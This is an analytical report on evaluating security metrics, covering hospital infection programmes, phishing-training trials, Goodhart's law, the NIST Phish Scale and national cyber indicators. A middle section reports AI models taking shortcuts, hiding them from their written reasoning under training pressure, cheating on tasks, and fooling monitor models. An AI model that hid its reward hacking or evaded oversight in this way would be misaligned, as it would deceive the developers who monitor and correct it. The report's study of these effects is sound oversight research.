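The English programme, called Matching Michigan, ran from 2009 to 2011 and included nearly all of the country's intensive care units. The units joined in four groups, starting with the north-east, and collected data for some months before training in the new methods. The average infection rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter days, almost exactly Michigan's final figure.

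Infection rates were lower after the programme than before it, but this comparison does not show that the programme caused the fall. Each new group of adult units started at about the rate that the previous group had reached after its training, which suggests that infections had already been falling in units that had not yet joined. The decline did not speed up after training. The programme did not target infections that patients had picked up before they reached intensive care, yet these fell in parallel.

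The most likely explanation is that English hospitals were improving anyway. The government and several charities were already campaigning against hospital infections, and many hospitals had introduced better disinfectants. A similar trend may partly explain Michigan's result, although its units started from a much higher infection rate and had more room to improve.

The English data do not prove that the programme was useless, because the comparison may understate its effect. Anyone could read the programme's methods online from the start, so units may have adopted them while they waited.

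*Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, which describes the 60% fall, also notes that units varied substantially in how they detected, diagnosed and reported infections. In a check of 17 units, the number of blood samples sent for testing ranged from about 5 to 40 per 100 patient days. A unit that tests less will find fewer infections, just as an agency that monitors less of its network will find fewer intruders.

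A staggered rollout gives stronger evidence if the organisers choose the order at random. Otherwise the keenest or most troubled units may go first, and differences between early and late joiners may not be due to the programme.

### Randomised trials of phishing training

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who takes part in the programme. If the trial is large enough, those who take part and those who don't will be alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured, so a later difference between the two groups probably comes from the programme.

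Ho and colleagues analysed a 2023 trial that randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent them eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing emails. Four groups received different kinds of embedded training, and people in the fifth saw only an error page when they clicked. The order of the emails varied in the same way within every group, so an unusually tempting message could not favour one group over another.

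*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a similar, earlier experiment by researchers at ETH Zurich. Over 15 months, a large company with logistics, finance and transport businesses sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. Half of the employees would see a training page if they fell for one.

In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) tested mandatory courses at a US financial technology firm. They compared a small group of staff who had not yet been trained with staff who had watched videos, some of whom had also done interactive exercises. Each of the 12,511 participants then received one fake email.

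| Trial | Clicked without training | Clicked with training | Difference (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 13.8% | 12.0% | −1.7 points |
| Lain and colleagues | 5.2% | 6.1% | +0.9 points |
| Rozema and Davis | 9.8% | 10.5% | +0.7 points |

The San Diego improvement is too consistent to dismiss as chance, but it is small. Among 10,000 employees, training would reduce the number who click on a typical message from about 1,380 to 1,200, and an attacker may need only one click. This is the programme's effect across all employees, including those who never clicked and so never saw the advice. Reading the advice carefully might help more, but an employer who pays for the programme gets the smaller overall effect.

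In the ETH Zurich experiment, the training group clicked 3,593 times and the other group 3,087 times. Chance is again a poor explanation for a difference this large, so this training probably made people more careless. In a later survey, 43% of the employees who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe.

In the same experiment, short warnings above the fake emails worked much better. Employees who saw them clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 times in an equally large group without warnings. But the company put these warnings only on its fake emails, so some employees may have learned to treat a warning as a sign of an exercise. The benefit could be smaller in everyday use, where warnings also appear on harmless messages.

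Rozema and Davis conclude from their trial that training is ineffective, but their untrained group of 462 people was too small to support that conclusion. Allowing for chance, the effect of training could have been anywhere between lowering the click rate by about 2 percentage points and raising it by 3.5. That range includes the improvement in San Diego. They also found that training seemed to help more with difficult emails than with easy ones, but dismissed this result as not significant, although its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual 5% threshold. With so few untrained people spread over three levels of difficulty, the result may still be due to chance, but it is worth testing in a larger trial.

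Newer and smaller studies have not changed the overall conclusion much. Lain, Jost and colleagues followed up the ETH Zurich experiment in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) and found small improvements from training. But Ho and colleagues point out that people who only received an email warning of consequences did just as well, so the benefit may come from the reminder rather than the lesson. Yeng et al. (2026) primed randomly chosen hospital staff before a fake attack and recorded fewer clicks among them, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

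Some comparisons within a randomised trial are not random. In San Diego, people who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later tests than people who received one but didn't finish it. Ho and colleagues think the lesson may have taught them something, because people who finished a plain page of advice showed no such benefit. But finishing the interactive lesson required answering every question, while finishing the page only required scrolling to the end, so the people who finished the lesson were probably more conscientious.

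They also found that each additional plain page someone completed was associated with an 18.5% higher likelihood of failure. This is probably also a selection effect, since only people who keep clicking can complete several pages. In the randomised comparison, both groups assigned to plain pages clicked less on average than the group without training.

### Completed courses, clicks and compromised accounts

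Managers could have learned almost nothing about these results from completion rates. At the financial technology firm, 89% of the staff assigned to training completed the study, but the training had no detectable benefit. In San Diego, an average of 84% of employees were up to date with a separate annual security course. People who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as people who were overdue. Since every employee had to take the course, this comparison shows only that any benefit did not fade noticeably over the year. But earlier studies found that such knowledge fades within months, so a large, lasting benefit is unlikely.

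Employees in San Diego completed 24% of the embedded lessons and left more than half of them within ten seconds. This may explain why the trials disagree with much of the earlier research. *A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods* covers 142 papers, most of which report positive effects. Many of the experiments took place in laboratories, where volunteers had agreed to pay attention, and in one they spent 15 minutes on the material. Some workplace studies had no untrained group, so the improvements they reported could have come from easier emails rather than better judgement.

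Even a well-run trial may measure the wrong thing. A click on a fake email is a proxy for a compromised account or computer, but the person who clicks may, for example, become suspicious and close the page. In the ETH Zurich experiment, 73% of clicks led to a dangerous step, such as entering a password, though the researchers could not record people who opened an attachment and did nothing more. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, staff clicked on 12.5% of the fake emails but entered login details in only 3.0% of cases where the test asked for them.

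Technical defences can also mean that click rates in phishing tests don't track real compromises. San Diego's security team configured its email system to let the fake messages through, whereas filters stop many real ones. A physical security key, or a password manager that doesn't fill in passwords on the wrong website, can make a click harmless. One employee who reports a phishing email can also protect everyone else. About 10% of the reports in the ETH Zurich experiment arrived within five minutes of the email.

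Click rates are therefore useful for comparing two kinds of training under the same conditions, but they are a poor estimate of how many break-ins either would prevent. A trial that counted hijacked accounts would measure this more directly, but it would need far more people because hijacked accounts are much rarer than clicks. Ho and colleagues mention a study of 7,089 Korean organisations in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. Incidents are a better outcome measure than clicks, but the study's design was weaker than a trial's because organisations that invest in training probably invest in other protections as well.

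### Password changes that weakened passwords

A security measure can also worsen people's behaviour while every compliance figure looks perfect. For years, many organisations made staff change their passwords every two or three months. The reasoning was partly sound, because a stolen password stops working once its owner replaces it.

People who know they will soon have to change their password tend to pick a weak one and then alter it slightly, such as by changing a final 7 to an 8. Anyone who has stolen the old password can often guess the new one. In 2017 NIST advised organisations to stop requiring routine changes and to force a change only when there was evidence that someone had obtained the password.

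A metric such as "share of passwords less than 90 days old" would have reached 100% under the old rule requiring routine changes. It measured whether people had changed their passwords, but the goal was to stop attackers from guessing them. To compare the two policies early on, an organisation could have exempted a random half of its staff from routine changes, then had testers try to guess everyone's current password from an old one.

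### Whether trials are ethical and practical

Critics object that a trial leaves some people unprotected, but this is true only if the measure works, which is what the trial is meant to find out. In the ETH Zurich experiment, people who received no training did better than those who were trained.

The objection is right in some cases, such as when attackers are already exploiting a flaw and a reliable fix exists. Nobody should then withhold the fix from half of an organisation to measure its value. Trials suit measures whose benefit is in real doubt, or which an organisation cannot give to everyone at once. In the second case somebody has to wait anyway, and choosing the order at random is at least as fair as starting with the department that complains most.

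Delaying the comparison group's training can also meet legal requirements. The financial technology firm had to train its staff every year, so Rozema and Davis gave the comparison group the same material after the study. The firm would let only a few hundred people wait, which made the results less precise.

The tests can do harm. The company in the ETH Zurich experiment cancelled a fake message from its chief executive because it caused confusion. Rozema and Davis left out distressing stories such as family emergencies, and San Diego's employees were assured that their results would not affect their jobs. These precautions matter because researchers usually can't ask for consent to each fake email without revealing the test.

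A harder practical problem is that attackers may respond to the trial by switching targets. Suppose two groups of 100 firms would each have 10 break-ins without a new defence. If one group gets the defence and criminals move three of those break-ins to the other group, the protected firms will have 7 and the unprotected firms 13. The trial will show a large benefit even though the total is still 20. Evaluators can look for this by checking whether break-ins in the unprotected group rise above their earlier level. They can also randomise whole regions or industries, if criminals are less likely to move between those than between neighbouring firms.

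Many government programmes could include a staggered trial at little extra cost. CISA, for example, could have drawn lots to decide which agencies to invite first to its outreach sessions on cloud settings. Before sessions began for the rest, it could have compared how many settings the two groups had adopted to learn whether the sessions made any difference, and every agency would still have received help.

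## Keeping a metric accurate once people are judged by it

The San Diego health system promised employees that their phishing results would not affect their jobs, but most metrics do have consequences. Managers use them to award bonuses, choose contractors and set budgets, so people gain from a good number whether or not it is accurate.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two social scientists described this problem in the 1970s. One was Charles Goodhart, a British economist, who noticed it in monetary policy. Central banks had begun to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. There are several ways to measure that amount, and each country tended to choose the one that had tracked national income most closely. By 1975 many of these measures had stopped tracking income reliably, and the problem seemed worst for the ones that banks had chosen as targets.

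In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted account of the law's origin, Goodhart recalls telling a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. The remark, later printed in his *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), was a joke based on limited evidence. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put it more bluntly, writing that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which leaves out Goodhart's qualification that regularities only tend to collapse.

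Some of the breakdown may have had nothing to do with pressure. If officials choose the measure with the best record out of several, part of that record is probably luck, so the measure will tend to do worse afterwards. But Goodhart also points out that people change their behaviour to meet a target, and that the authorities may overlook manipulation so they can claim success.

The US psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more officials use a social statistic to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. His claim is broader than Goodhart's law, which is about the link between a measure and a goal, because it adds that the work itself can get worse. In one of his examples, a school programme in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to specific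 questions. The scores stopped showing what pupils knew, and the pupils got worse teaching. Campbell admitted that the evidence for his law was mostly anecdotal.

Neither law explains how a particular metric will fail. Staff may hide bad cases or choose easy ones, a score may improve while the property it is meant to measure does not, and attackers may move to something nobody is measuring. Each of these failures needs a different check.

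### Bonuses for low injury rates

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government-owned power company, paid a contractor bonuses for keeping injury rates low at its nuclear plants. Between 2004 and 2006, the contractor's safety manager failed to properly record more than 80 injuries, including broken bones and torn ligaments. The contractor collected over $2.5 million in bonuses based on the false rates. In 2013 a court sentenced the manager to six and a half years in prison, according to the US Department of Justice. Some workers testified that they got proper treatment late or not at all, the kind of harm Campbell's law predicts.

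Injuries can also go unrecorded without anyone committing fraud. If a crew shares a prize for a month without injuries, a worker with a sprained wrist may keep quiet so that colleagues don't lose it. Suppose a site has 20 injuries a year, four of them serious, and records all four serious ones and 12 of the 16 minor ones. If the prize halves the number of minor injuries that workers report, the recorded total falls from 16 to 10, or by 38%, although just as many people were hurt. Serious injuries are harder to hide, so their share of the recorded total rises from 25% to 40%. An auditor can treat such a rise as a warning sign, though it could also mean that the site has prevented many minor accidents.

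### Easier phishing tests

A security team that runs phishing tests can improve its results, perhaps without intending to, by sending emails that are easier to spot. In *A Phish Scale*, Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2019) note that security chiefs have to defend training budgets when click rates don't fall. They warn that a low click rate may only mean that the emails were too easy to spot, had little to do with people's work, or resembled earlier tests.

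Suppose a team sends staff five hard phishing test emails and five easy ones in a year, with click rates of 25% on the hard emails and 5% on the easy ones. The average is 15%. The next year it sends one hard email and nine easy ones, and the rates rise to 28% and 6%. The average falls to 8.2%, so the team can report a 45% improvement even though staff did worse on both kinds of email.

NIST developed the Phish Scale to rate how hard a fake email is to spot. *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) describes the current method. The rater first counts the cues in the email, such as spelling mistakes, a generic greeting or time pressure. More cues make a fake email easier to spot.

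The rater then scores how well the email fits its recipients. Four elements raise the score: whether the email imitates a workplace process, is relevant to the recipients' jobs, matches current events, and makes people worry about ignoring it. A fifth element, earlier training or warnings, lowers the score. Each element is worth 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 points. A total of 18 or more is a strong fit, 11 to 17 medium, and 10 or less weak.

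| Cues in the email | Weak fit | Medium fit | Strong fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Moderately difficult | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| 9–14 | Moderately to least difficult | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |
| 15 or more | Least difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult |

For the finance department, a fake overdue invoice with seven cues might score 6, 8, 2 and 6 on the first four elements, minus 4 for training. The total of 18 makes the email very difficult. For engineers, who don't pay invoices, the same email might score 2, 0, 2 and 4, again minus 4. The total of 4 makes it only moderately difficult.

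If the team reports click rates separately for each level of difficulty, a switch to easier emails no longer looks like progress. But the difficulty scores depend on judgement, and a team that rates its own emails can excuse a bad result by calling the email very difficult. Training can also change an email's rating from one year to the next. If a course raised the finance department's training score from 4 to 6, the invoice email's total would drop to 16, and a version with ten cues would go from very difficult to moderately difficult without any change to the email. Teams should therefore keep the training score fixed when they compare years.

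Organisations around the world have adopted the scale, according to NIST (2023), but that doesn't establish its accuracy. Steves and colleagues originally tried it on only seven exercises and called for tests on a wider variety of emails.

### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

When developers train AI models, a metric can also improve even though the property it is meant to measure does not. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to pass an automatic check without doing the task.

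In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them in its reasoning. If it doesn't mention them, it still gets the reward for taking them, so training can easily strengthen that habit. The reasoning looks equally clean in both cases, so someone who saw only the 61% fall would have reported progress. In the terms used for incident counts, the penalty had lowered the detection rate.

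How much the model really improved depends on whether the two percentages are shares of all shortcuts or of all tasks. If they are shares of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took before the penalty, it discussed about 89 openly and left 11 unmentioned, compared with about 35 and 20 afterwards. The total would have fallen by a little under half, while unmentioned shortcuts, the hardest to catch, would have risen by more than three-quarters. If the percentages are shares of tasks, unmentioned shortcuts more than tripled, and the total would have risen unless the model openly discussed shortcuts in more than about 41% of tasks before the penalty. Either way, the 61% fall in openly discussed shortcuts overstates the improvement.

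Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. It accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to training pressure in around 8% of training episodes, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. This was at least the second such incident at the company.

### Card fraud after chip and PIN

Sometimes a metric is accurate and nobody has manipulated it, but the harm has moved elsewhere. In the mid-2000s British shops replaced card users' signatures with a PIN, which the terminal checked against a chip in the card. Fraud in UK shops fell from about £219 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007, according to APACS, then the trade body for UK payments. A manager responsible only for shops could truthfully have reported a fall of two-thirds.

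Over the same period, fraud by phone, post and internet, where a thief needs only the card's details, rose from about £151 million to £291 million. Fraud abroad rose from about £93 million to £208 million, because criminals could still use copied cards in countries without chip terminals. Total card fraud grew by 6%, from £505 million to £535 million.

The fall in shop fraud clearly overstates how much chip and PIN saved. Still, total fraud might have been much higher without the new cards, since online shopping was growing fast and some of the rise in online fraud would have happened anyway.

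### Safeguards and their costs

The first step is to have someone who gains nothing from a good score do the measuring, as the UK government did when it brought in independent reviewers. Outsiders can measure AI models too, as the startup Gray Swan does when it tests how often models from different developers cheat on tasks. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

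Outside measurement costs money and may require giving outsiders access to sensitive systems. It works poorly if the organisation under review chooses and pays a reviewer who hopes to be hired again. A separate reviewer can also be easy to mislead. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by another OpenAI model. Astra missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the other model's actions, but 51% when it also read that model's reasoning. The institute warns that related models may have the same blind spots.

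Next, someone should audit a random sample of cases, using a list that the staff under review do not control. Checking clinic visits, for example, might reveal injuries that are missing from the injury reports. If 5% of visits are for unrecorded injuries, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.5% are, the chance drops to 26%, so a small audit can detect widespread concealment but will usually miss rare cases. Audits take skilled people's time, and they fail when no independent list exists, as with intrusions that nobody noticed.

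Keeping some test items secret prevents people from preparing for those items. In November 2026 a popular ranking of AI models, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, switched to a new set of tasks, many of them secret. Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*. It would explain the drop if developers had tuned those models to the public tasks. But the new tasks were also deliberately ambiguous, so they may have tested different skills. It is hard to tell which explanation is right because outsiders cannot inspect the secret tasks. Secret items can also leak, and secrecy helps less if an AI model can recognise that it is being tested.

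Each metric also needs a partner that will get worse, or at least fail to improve, if someone games the first one.

| Metric | How it can improve without real progress | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded injuries | People hide cases | Clinic visits and medical claims |
| Clicks on fake emails | The team sends easier emails | Click rate at each level of difficulty |
| Shortcuts mentioned in a model's reasoning | The model leaves them out | Shortcuts found by checking its actions |
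| Card fraud in shops | Criminals move online or abroad | Total card fraud |

Pairing a metric with a second one requires another source of data, and somebody has to decide what to do when the two disagree. The second metric also stops working if managers start to reward it, because it then comes under the same pressure as the first.

Designers should replace some test items each year, since people learn the old ones, but keep a common core so that results stay comparable. Suppose staff click on 12% of 20 fake emails in one year, and also on 12% of the ten that the team plans to reuse. The next year they click on 10% of those ten and 18% of ten new ones. The overall rate rises to 14%, but the results on the reused emails suggest that staff improved and the new emails were harder. Staff may instead have remembered the old emails. Good new items take a lot of work to write, and the core becomes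 less reliable each time people see it, so it is best to send the reused emails to people who haven't received them before.

Managers should not reward low counts of things that staff can leave unreported, such as injuries. They could instead pay a contractor a bonus for repairing hazards, once an inspector has confirmed the repairs. This costs more to run than a bonus based on a single number, and people can game it too, for example by repairing many trivial hazards. Even without a bonus for low injury rates, contractors will still be under pressure to hide injuries if clients use those rates to choose between them.

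Google describes a similar rule for its models in a safety report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The company says it avoids using the output of its monitors as a training signal, so that the models' reasoning stays useful for detecting misbehaviour. Developers who see misbehaviour in the reasoning therefore give up the most direct way of training it away. The rule may also be too weak. In small experiments described in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised a model only for mentioning in its final answer that it had cheated, and the admission disappeared from its reasoning as well.

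### When an imperfect target still helps

People can game a target and improve their work at the same time. In the 2000s, England's health service pressed hospitals to deal with almost all emergency patients within four hours. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimate that the target shortened affected patients' waits by about 19 minutes. It also distorted medical decisions by leading doctors to admit more patients to wards, which was expensive. Yet deaths among these patients fell by 14%.

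The result on deaths is the most persuasive part, because the target did not reward hospitals for reducing deaths and deaths are very hard to hide. But the study was not a randomised trial. The researchers used the pattern of waiting times around the four-hour mark to estimate what would have happened without the target, so their result depends on that estimate being correct.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which AI models made real gains during training but also exploited flaws in their scoring more often as they became more capable. A target that does more good than harm for one model may therefore need to be checked again for the next.

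Security managers can test their targets as the hospital study did, by tracking an outcome that nobody is rewarded for. An agency with a 30-day deadline for repairing critical flaws could count break-ins through flaws known for more than 30 days. If the share of repairs made on time rises from 60% to 95% but these break-ins don't become rarer over several years, staff may be closing repair tickets without fixing the machines, or fixing the flaws that attackers were least likely to use.

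## Combining indicators to judge national cyber defence

A government has no single figure that shows whether the whole country is becoming easier to defend, whereas an agency can check its repair deadline against its own break-ins. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, said that "we are drowning in metrics but still have a lack of measurability". Incident counts depend on who reports, loss estimates differ more than a thousandfold, and the worst attacks are too rare to show a trend.

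### The Healey and Jain framework

In *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (2025), Healey and Jain of Columbia University have tried to combine existing figures instead of searching for a perfect one. They sort indicators into three groups. Threat indicators describe how attackers work and what it costs them, vulnerability indicators describe weaknesses in the systems they target, and consequence indicators describe the harm attacks cause. In *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called this the first framework for judging how everyone is doing collectively.

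For each indicator, Healey and Jain describe what should happen if defenders are gaining. Attackers should have to switch from easy methods, such as logging in with stolen passwords, to harder ones. Victims should find intruders sooner. Software makers should release software with fewer severe flaws, and users should install fixes so quickly that attackers cannot exploit the same flaw year after year. Incidents should become rarer and cost less.

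In an earlier slide presentation, *Is Defense Winning?*, Healey, Jain and Dab (2024) concede that many of these predictions are ambiguous on their own. They become useful in groups because several indicators should move together if defenders are making attackers' work harder, and few other explanations would fit that pattern.

Under the framework, defenders are winning if attacks keep getting harder and more expensive relative to defence, an aim Healey and Jain took from the 2023 US strategy. This test gives less weight to damage, and they acknowledge that harm can grow even while defenders are winning, because the remaining attackers may be fewer but more capable. The White House released a new strategy in March 2026, which speakers compare with its predecessors in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Cyber Threats and the New Cyber Strategy for America* (2026). The framework's predictions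 can be tested under either strategy.

### Predicting the curve before acting

Healey (2024), in *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Defensibility and Deterrence*, sets out four steps for judging a policy:

1. Choose indicators, with targets where possible. One of Healey's examples is to cut the average time to detect an intruder to less than 24 hours by 2030, from seven to ten days in 2024.
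2. Draw the baseline curve, which shows how each indicator has moved so far.
3. State in advance how the policy should change the curve.
4. Track what happens.

Healey argues that rough data are good enough for the baseline. A central banker does not need to know whether inflation is 7.6% or 7.8% to see that it is high and rising. But, as with incident counts, rough data are good enough only if the error stays about the same from year to year.

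Policymakers most often skip the third step, predicting the policy's effect. Suppose a country has 100 serious incidents a year, and the number has been growing by 20% annually. The government introduces a policy, and three years later there are 133 incidents a year. That is a third more than before the policy, but 23% fewer than the 173 expected on the old trend. Officials who predicted slower growth can claim success, while those who promised a fall have failed. If nobody made a prediction, supporters and critics can both cite the result as evidence for their view.

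The predicted shape also determines when to judge the policy. If attackers adapt, a sharp drop may level off after a few months. An evaluator who expected a steady decline would then judge the policy too favourably after one year and too harshly after three.

Healey draws separate curves for defensibility and deterrence. Defensibility covers harm from all attackers, while deterrence covers only the states the US most wants to discourage, mainly Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. A policy can affect one without the other. Safer programming languages should hinder ordinary criminals, but a patient intelligence agency will probably find another way in.

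Healey's main example of a missing prediction is "defending forward", the US military's policy of disrupting foreign hackers before they strike. Its supporters made strong claims, and some academics called it a strategic "imperative". Those claims imply a large drop in attacks by hostile states, but nobody said whether to expect a sudden fall or slower growth. Healey concludes that it is therefore hard to tell whether the policy is working. Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, argues that such disruption may burden attackers but is unlikely to bring long-term stability. That view also implies a curve, in which attacks fall temporarily and then rise again.

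As Healey notes, even a correct prediction establishes only a correlation. But making the prediction in advance stops people from choosing an explanation after they have seen the data.

### What a rise in zero-days means

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has released a fix. Google counted 97 in 2023, over 50% more than in 2022. The increase may mean that attackers became more capable or that defenders got better at noticing zero-days. Under Healey and Jain's framework, it could also be a sign of progress, if users now fix known flaws so quickly that attackers have to spend money on new ones.

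If that reading is right, the number and price of zero-days should both rise while old flaws become less useful. Prices have risen. Healey and colleagues cite an increase from $3 million in 2019 to $5 million in 2024 for a set of flaws that lets an attacker break into an iPhone without any action by its owner. But more buyers would also push up prices. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 Google attributed more zero-days to companies that sell spying tools than to traditional state espionage groups, for the first time since it began tracking them.

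| Explanation | Number found | Price | Attacks through old flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast patching forces attackers to use new flaws | Up | Up | Down |
| More buyers want zero-days | Up | Up | Little change |
| Defenders notice more of them | Up | Little change | Little change |
| AI makes them cheaper to find | Up | Down | Little change |

The count is the same in every row, so it cannot show by itself which of the four explanations is correct. That also requires measuring price and the use of old flaws.

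Later counts are also hard to interpret. Google recorded 78 zero-days in 2024 and 90 in 2025, a difference that could be due to chance, and has revised the 2023 figure to 100. Some attacks discovered in 2025 combined three or more flaws, each counted separately. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 2025 zero-days, a much smaller share than in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues think browser defences are working, but also that attackers have become better at hiding, which would lower the count without making anyone safer.

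### What the indicators showed in 2025

Healey and Jain collected most of their data from security companies. The table gives some of their main findings.

| Group | Prediction if defenders are gaining | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Victims find intruders sooner | From over 400 days in 2011 to about a dozen |
| Threat | Fewer breaches rely on tricking someone | Down by roughly 25% |
| Vulnerability | More applications are free of the most common serious flaws | From 32% in 2020 to 52% in 2025 |
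| Vulnerability | Organisations fix serious flaws sooner | From a median of 112 days in 2017 to 37 |
| Consequence | Incidents become rarer | 6.5 times as many reported per quarter as in 2008 |
| Consequence | Incidents cost less | Median loss 15.2 times as high as in 2008 |

The detection figure comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins. Ransomware gangs announce themselves when they demand payment, which shortens the average, but Healey and Jain report that the improvement remains after allowing for this. The figure on applications comes from Veracode, which scans software for flaws.

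Indicators of threat and vulnerability therefore improved, while most measures of harm got worse. One exception was ransomware gangs' revenue, which fell by 35% in 2024, partly because more victims refused to pay. The number of victims was still at or near a record. Insurance payouts for catastrophic incidents also fell. Healey and Jain found no solid data on deaths.

Better reporting could explain much of the rise in incidents. It explains the rise in the median loss less easily, because the median would have fallen if companies had only started to report more minor incidents. But the published median will be too high if companies disclose a figure mainly when the loss is large, and few disclose one at all. Scott found that only seven of nearly 200 incident disclosures by US listed companies included a cost. The median loss rose 15-fold, but the median loss relative to a firm's revenue rose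 nearly eightfold, so part of the increase probably reflects victims with larger revenues.

One threat indicator, the average time attackers take to exploit a newly disclosed flaw, is harder to interpret. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to five in 2023. Healey and Jain count this as a positive sign, because faster patching may be forcing attackers to hurry, but it could equally mean that attackers have become faster. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the latest average at minus seven days, meaning that exploitation typically began a week before a fix existed. Counting every shorter time as progress would therefore give defenders their best scores when attackers exploit flaws before anyone can patch them.

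### Scott's case for judging by harm

Scott sorts metrics into inputs, attributes and outcomes. Inputs are outside forces such as laws and market incentives. Attributes describe the digital world itself, including the number of flaws and the share of accounts with extra protection. Outcomes are the benefits and harms of the digital world. Scott divides the harms into lost money, physical injury, interrupted services and stolen information.

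In its latest annual review, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a US policy group, found federal efforts slipping for the first time since 2019. CPO Magazine's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission* gives cuts to budgets, staff and diplomacy as the main reasons. These are mostly changes in inputs, which may well lead to more harm but do not measure it.

Most of Healey and Jain's threat and vulnerability indicators are attributes in Scott's scheme. Scott objects to relying on them because each matters only under an assumption about how it affects harm. For example, one kind of programming error made up about half of the memory-safety flaws Microsoft patched in 2015 but only 15% in 2022, while almost every other kind became more common. Without data on the damage each kind caused, the decline does not show that Microsoft's customers were safer.

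Scott describes three ways to interpret harm data, including raw totals, which show how much damage occurred, and adjusted figures, which divide that damage by exposure. Harm per dollar of online business can fall even as total harm rises. Scott cites a 2015 study by Eric Jardine that adjusted cybercrime figures for the size of the internet and found that most had improved or at least not worsened. The denominator should suit the harm, so population works for fraud against individuals, while economic output is better for ransoms paid by businesses.

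The third reading concerns catastrophes. One dataset lists 25 incidents that each cost at least $800 million, with an average of $14.8 billion. It omits the SolarWinds breach, in which attackers hid malicious code in updates to widely used software. One analysis put the cost of responding to that breach at $100 billion, which would raise the average to about $18 billion. Because a single event can change the average this much, Scott accepts that attributes are useful here. For instance, the number of organisations that depend on the same cloud provider is a better indicator of the danger of a catastrophe than several years without one.

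The two approaches are fairly close, because Healey and Jain also include harm and say that progress on threat and vulnerability matters little unless harm falls too. They want incidents to fall even as more of life moves online, just as some economies have grown while their carbon emissions fell. That standard is demanding, since harm adjusted for exposure could improve without incidents falling.

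The difference matters when the groups of indicators show different trends, as they did in 2025. Healey and Jain thought defenders might finally be gaining the advantage. By Scott's standard, nobody could say the country was safer until harm fell. That standard is right for judging safety, but harm data arrive late and miss unnoticed thefts. A government that watched only harm would learn that its defences had weakened after people had already been harmed. Threat and vulnerability indicators can give earlier warning if someone has tested their link to harm.

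### Whose security the vendors measure

The groups may have diverged in 2025 partly because they describe different organisations. Veracode scans software and Mandiant investigates break-ins for paying customers, so smaller organisations with little money for security are probably scarce in both datasets. Since 2008, companies with revenue above $1 billion have become a third less likely to have an incident, while small businesses have become twice as likely to have one, according to figures from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, cited by Healey and Jain. If most of the progress is at large companies, vendors will record it even as national harm rises.

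Cyentia's figures are not entirely clear. Cyentia also finds that a typical firm is 3.7 times as likely to have an incident as it was in 2008. Both results can be true only if medium-sized firms fared much worse than small ones, or if the two calculations define firms or incidents differently.

Scott also worries that security vendors have a commercial interest in the results they publish, and that they can stop publishing or remove old reports. Commercial bias probably doesn't explain the good news of 2025, since a firm selling protection gains more from alarming figures, but such a firm may also want to show that its customers are improving.

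Healey and Jain rely on agreement between sources to make up for such flaws. This works only if the sources are independent, and some are not. Google and Mandiant are one company, and Cyentia Institute's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) analyses Veracode's scans.

### The indicators in 2026

Columbia does not appear to have published the annual progress report planned for the project's third phase. Newer data from some of the same companies are less encouraging. In the table, the detection figures come from Kutscher, the patching figures from Verizon's yearly breach report as described by SecurityWeek (2026), and the software figures from Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026).

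| Prediction if defenders are gaining | Previous edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Victims find intruders sooner (median) | 11 days | 14 days |
| More victims find the intruder themselves | 43% | 52% |
| Organisations finish patching sooner (median) | 32 days | 43 days |
| They patch more of the flaws on CISA's list of those under attack | 38% | 26% |
| More applications are free of the most common serious flaws | 52% | 50% |
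| Fewer flaws are both severe and easy to exploit | 8.3% | 11.3% |

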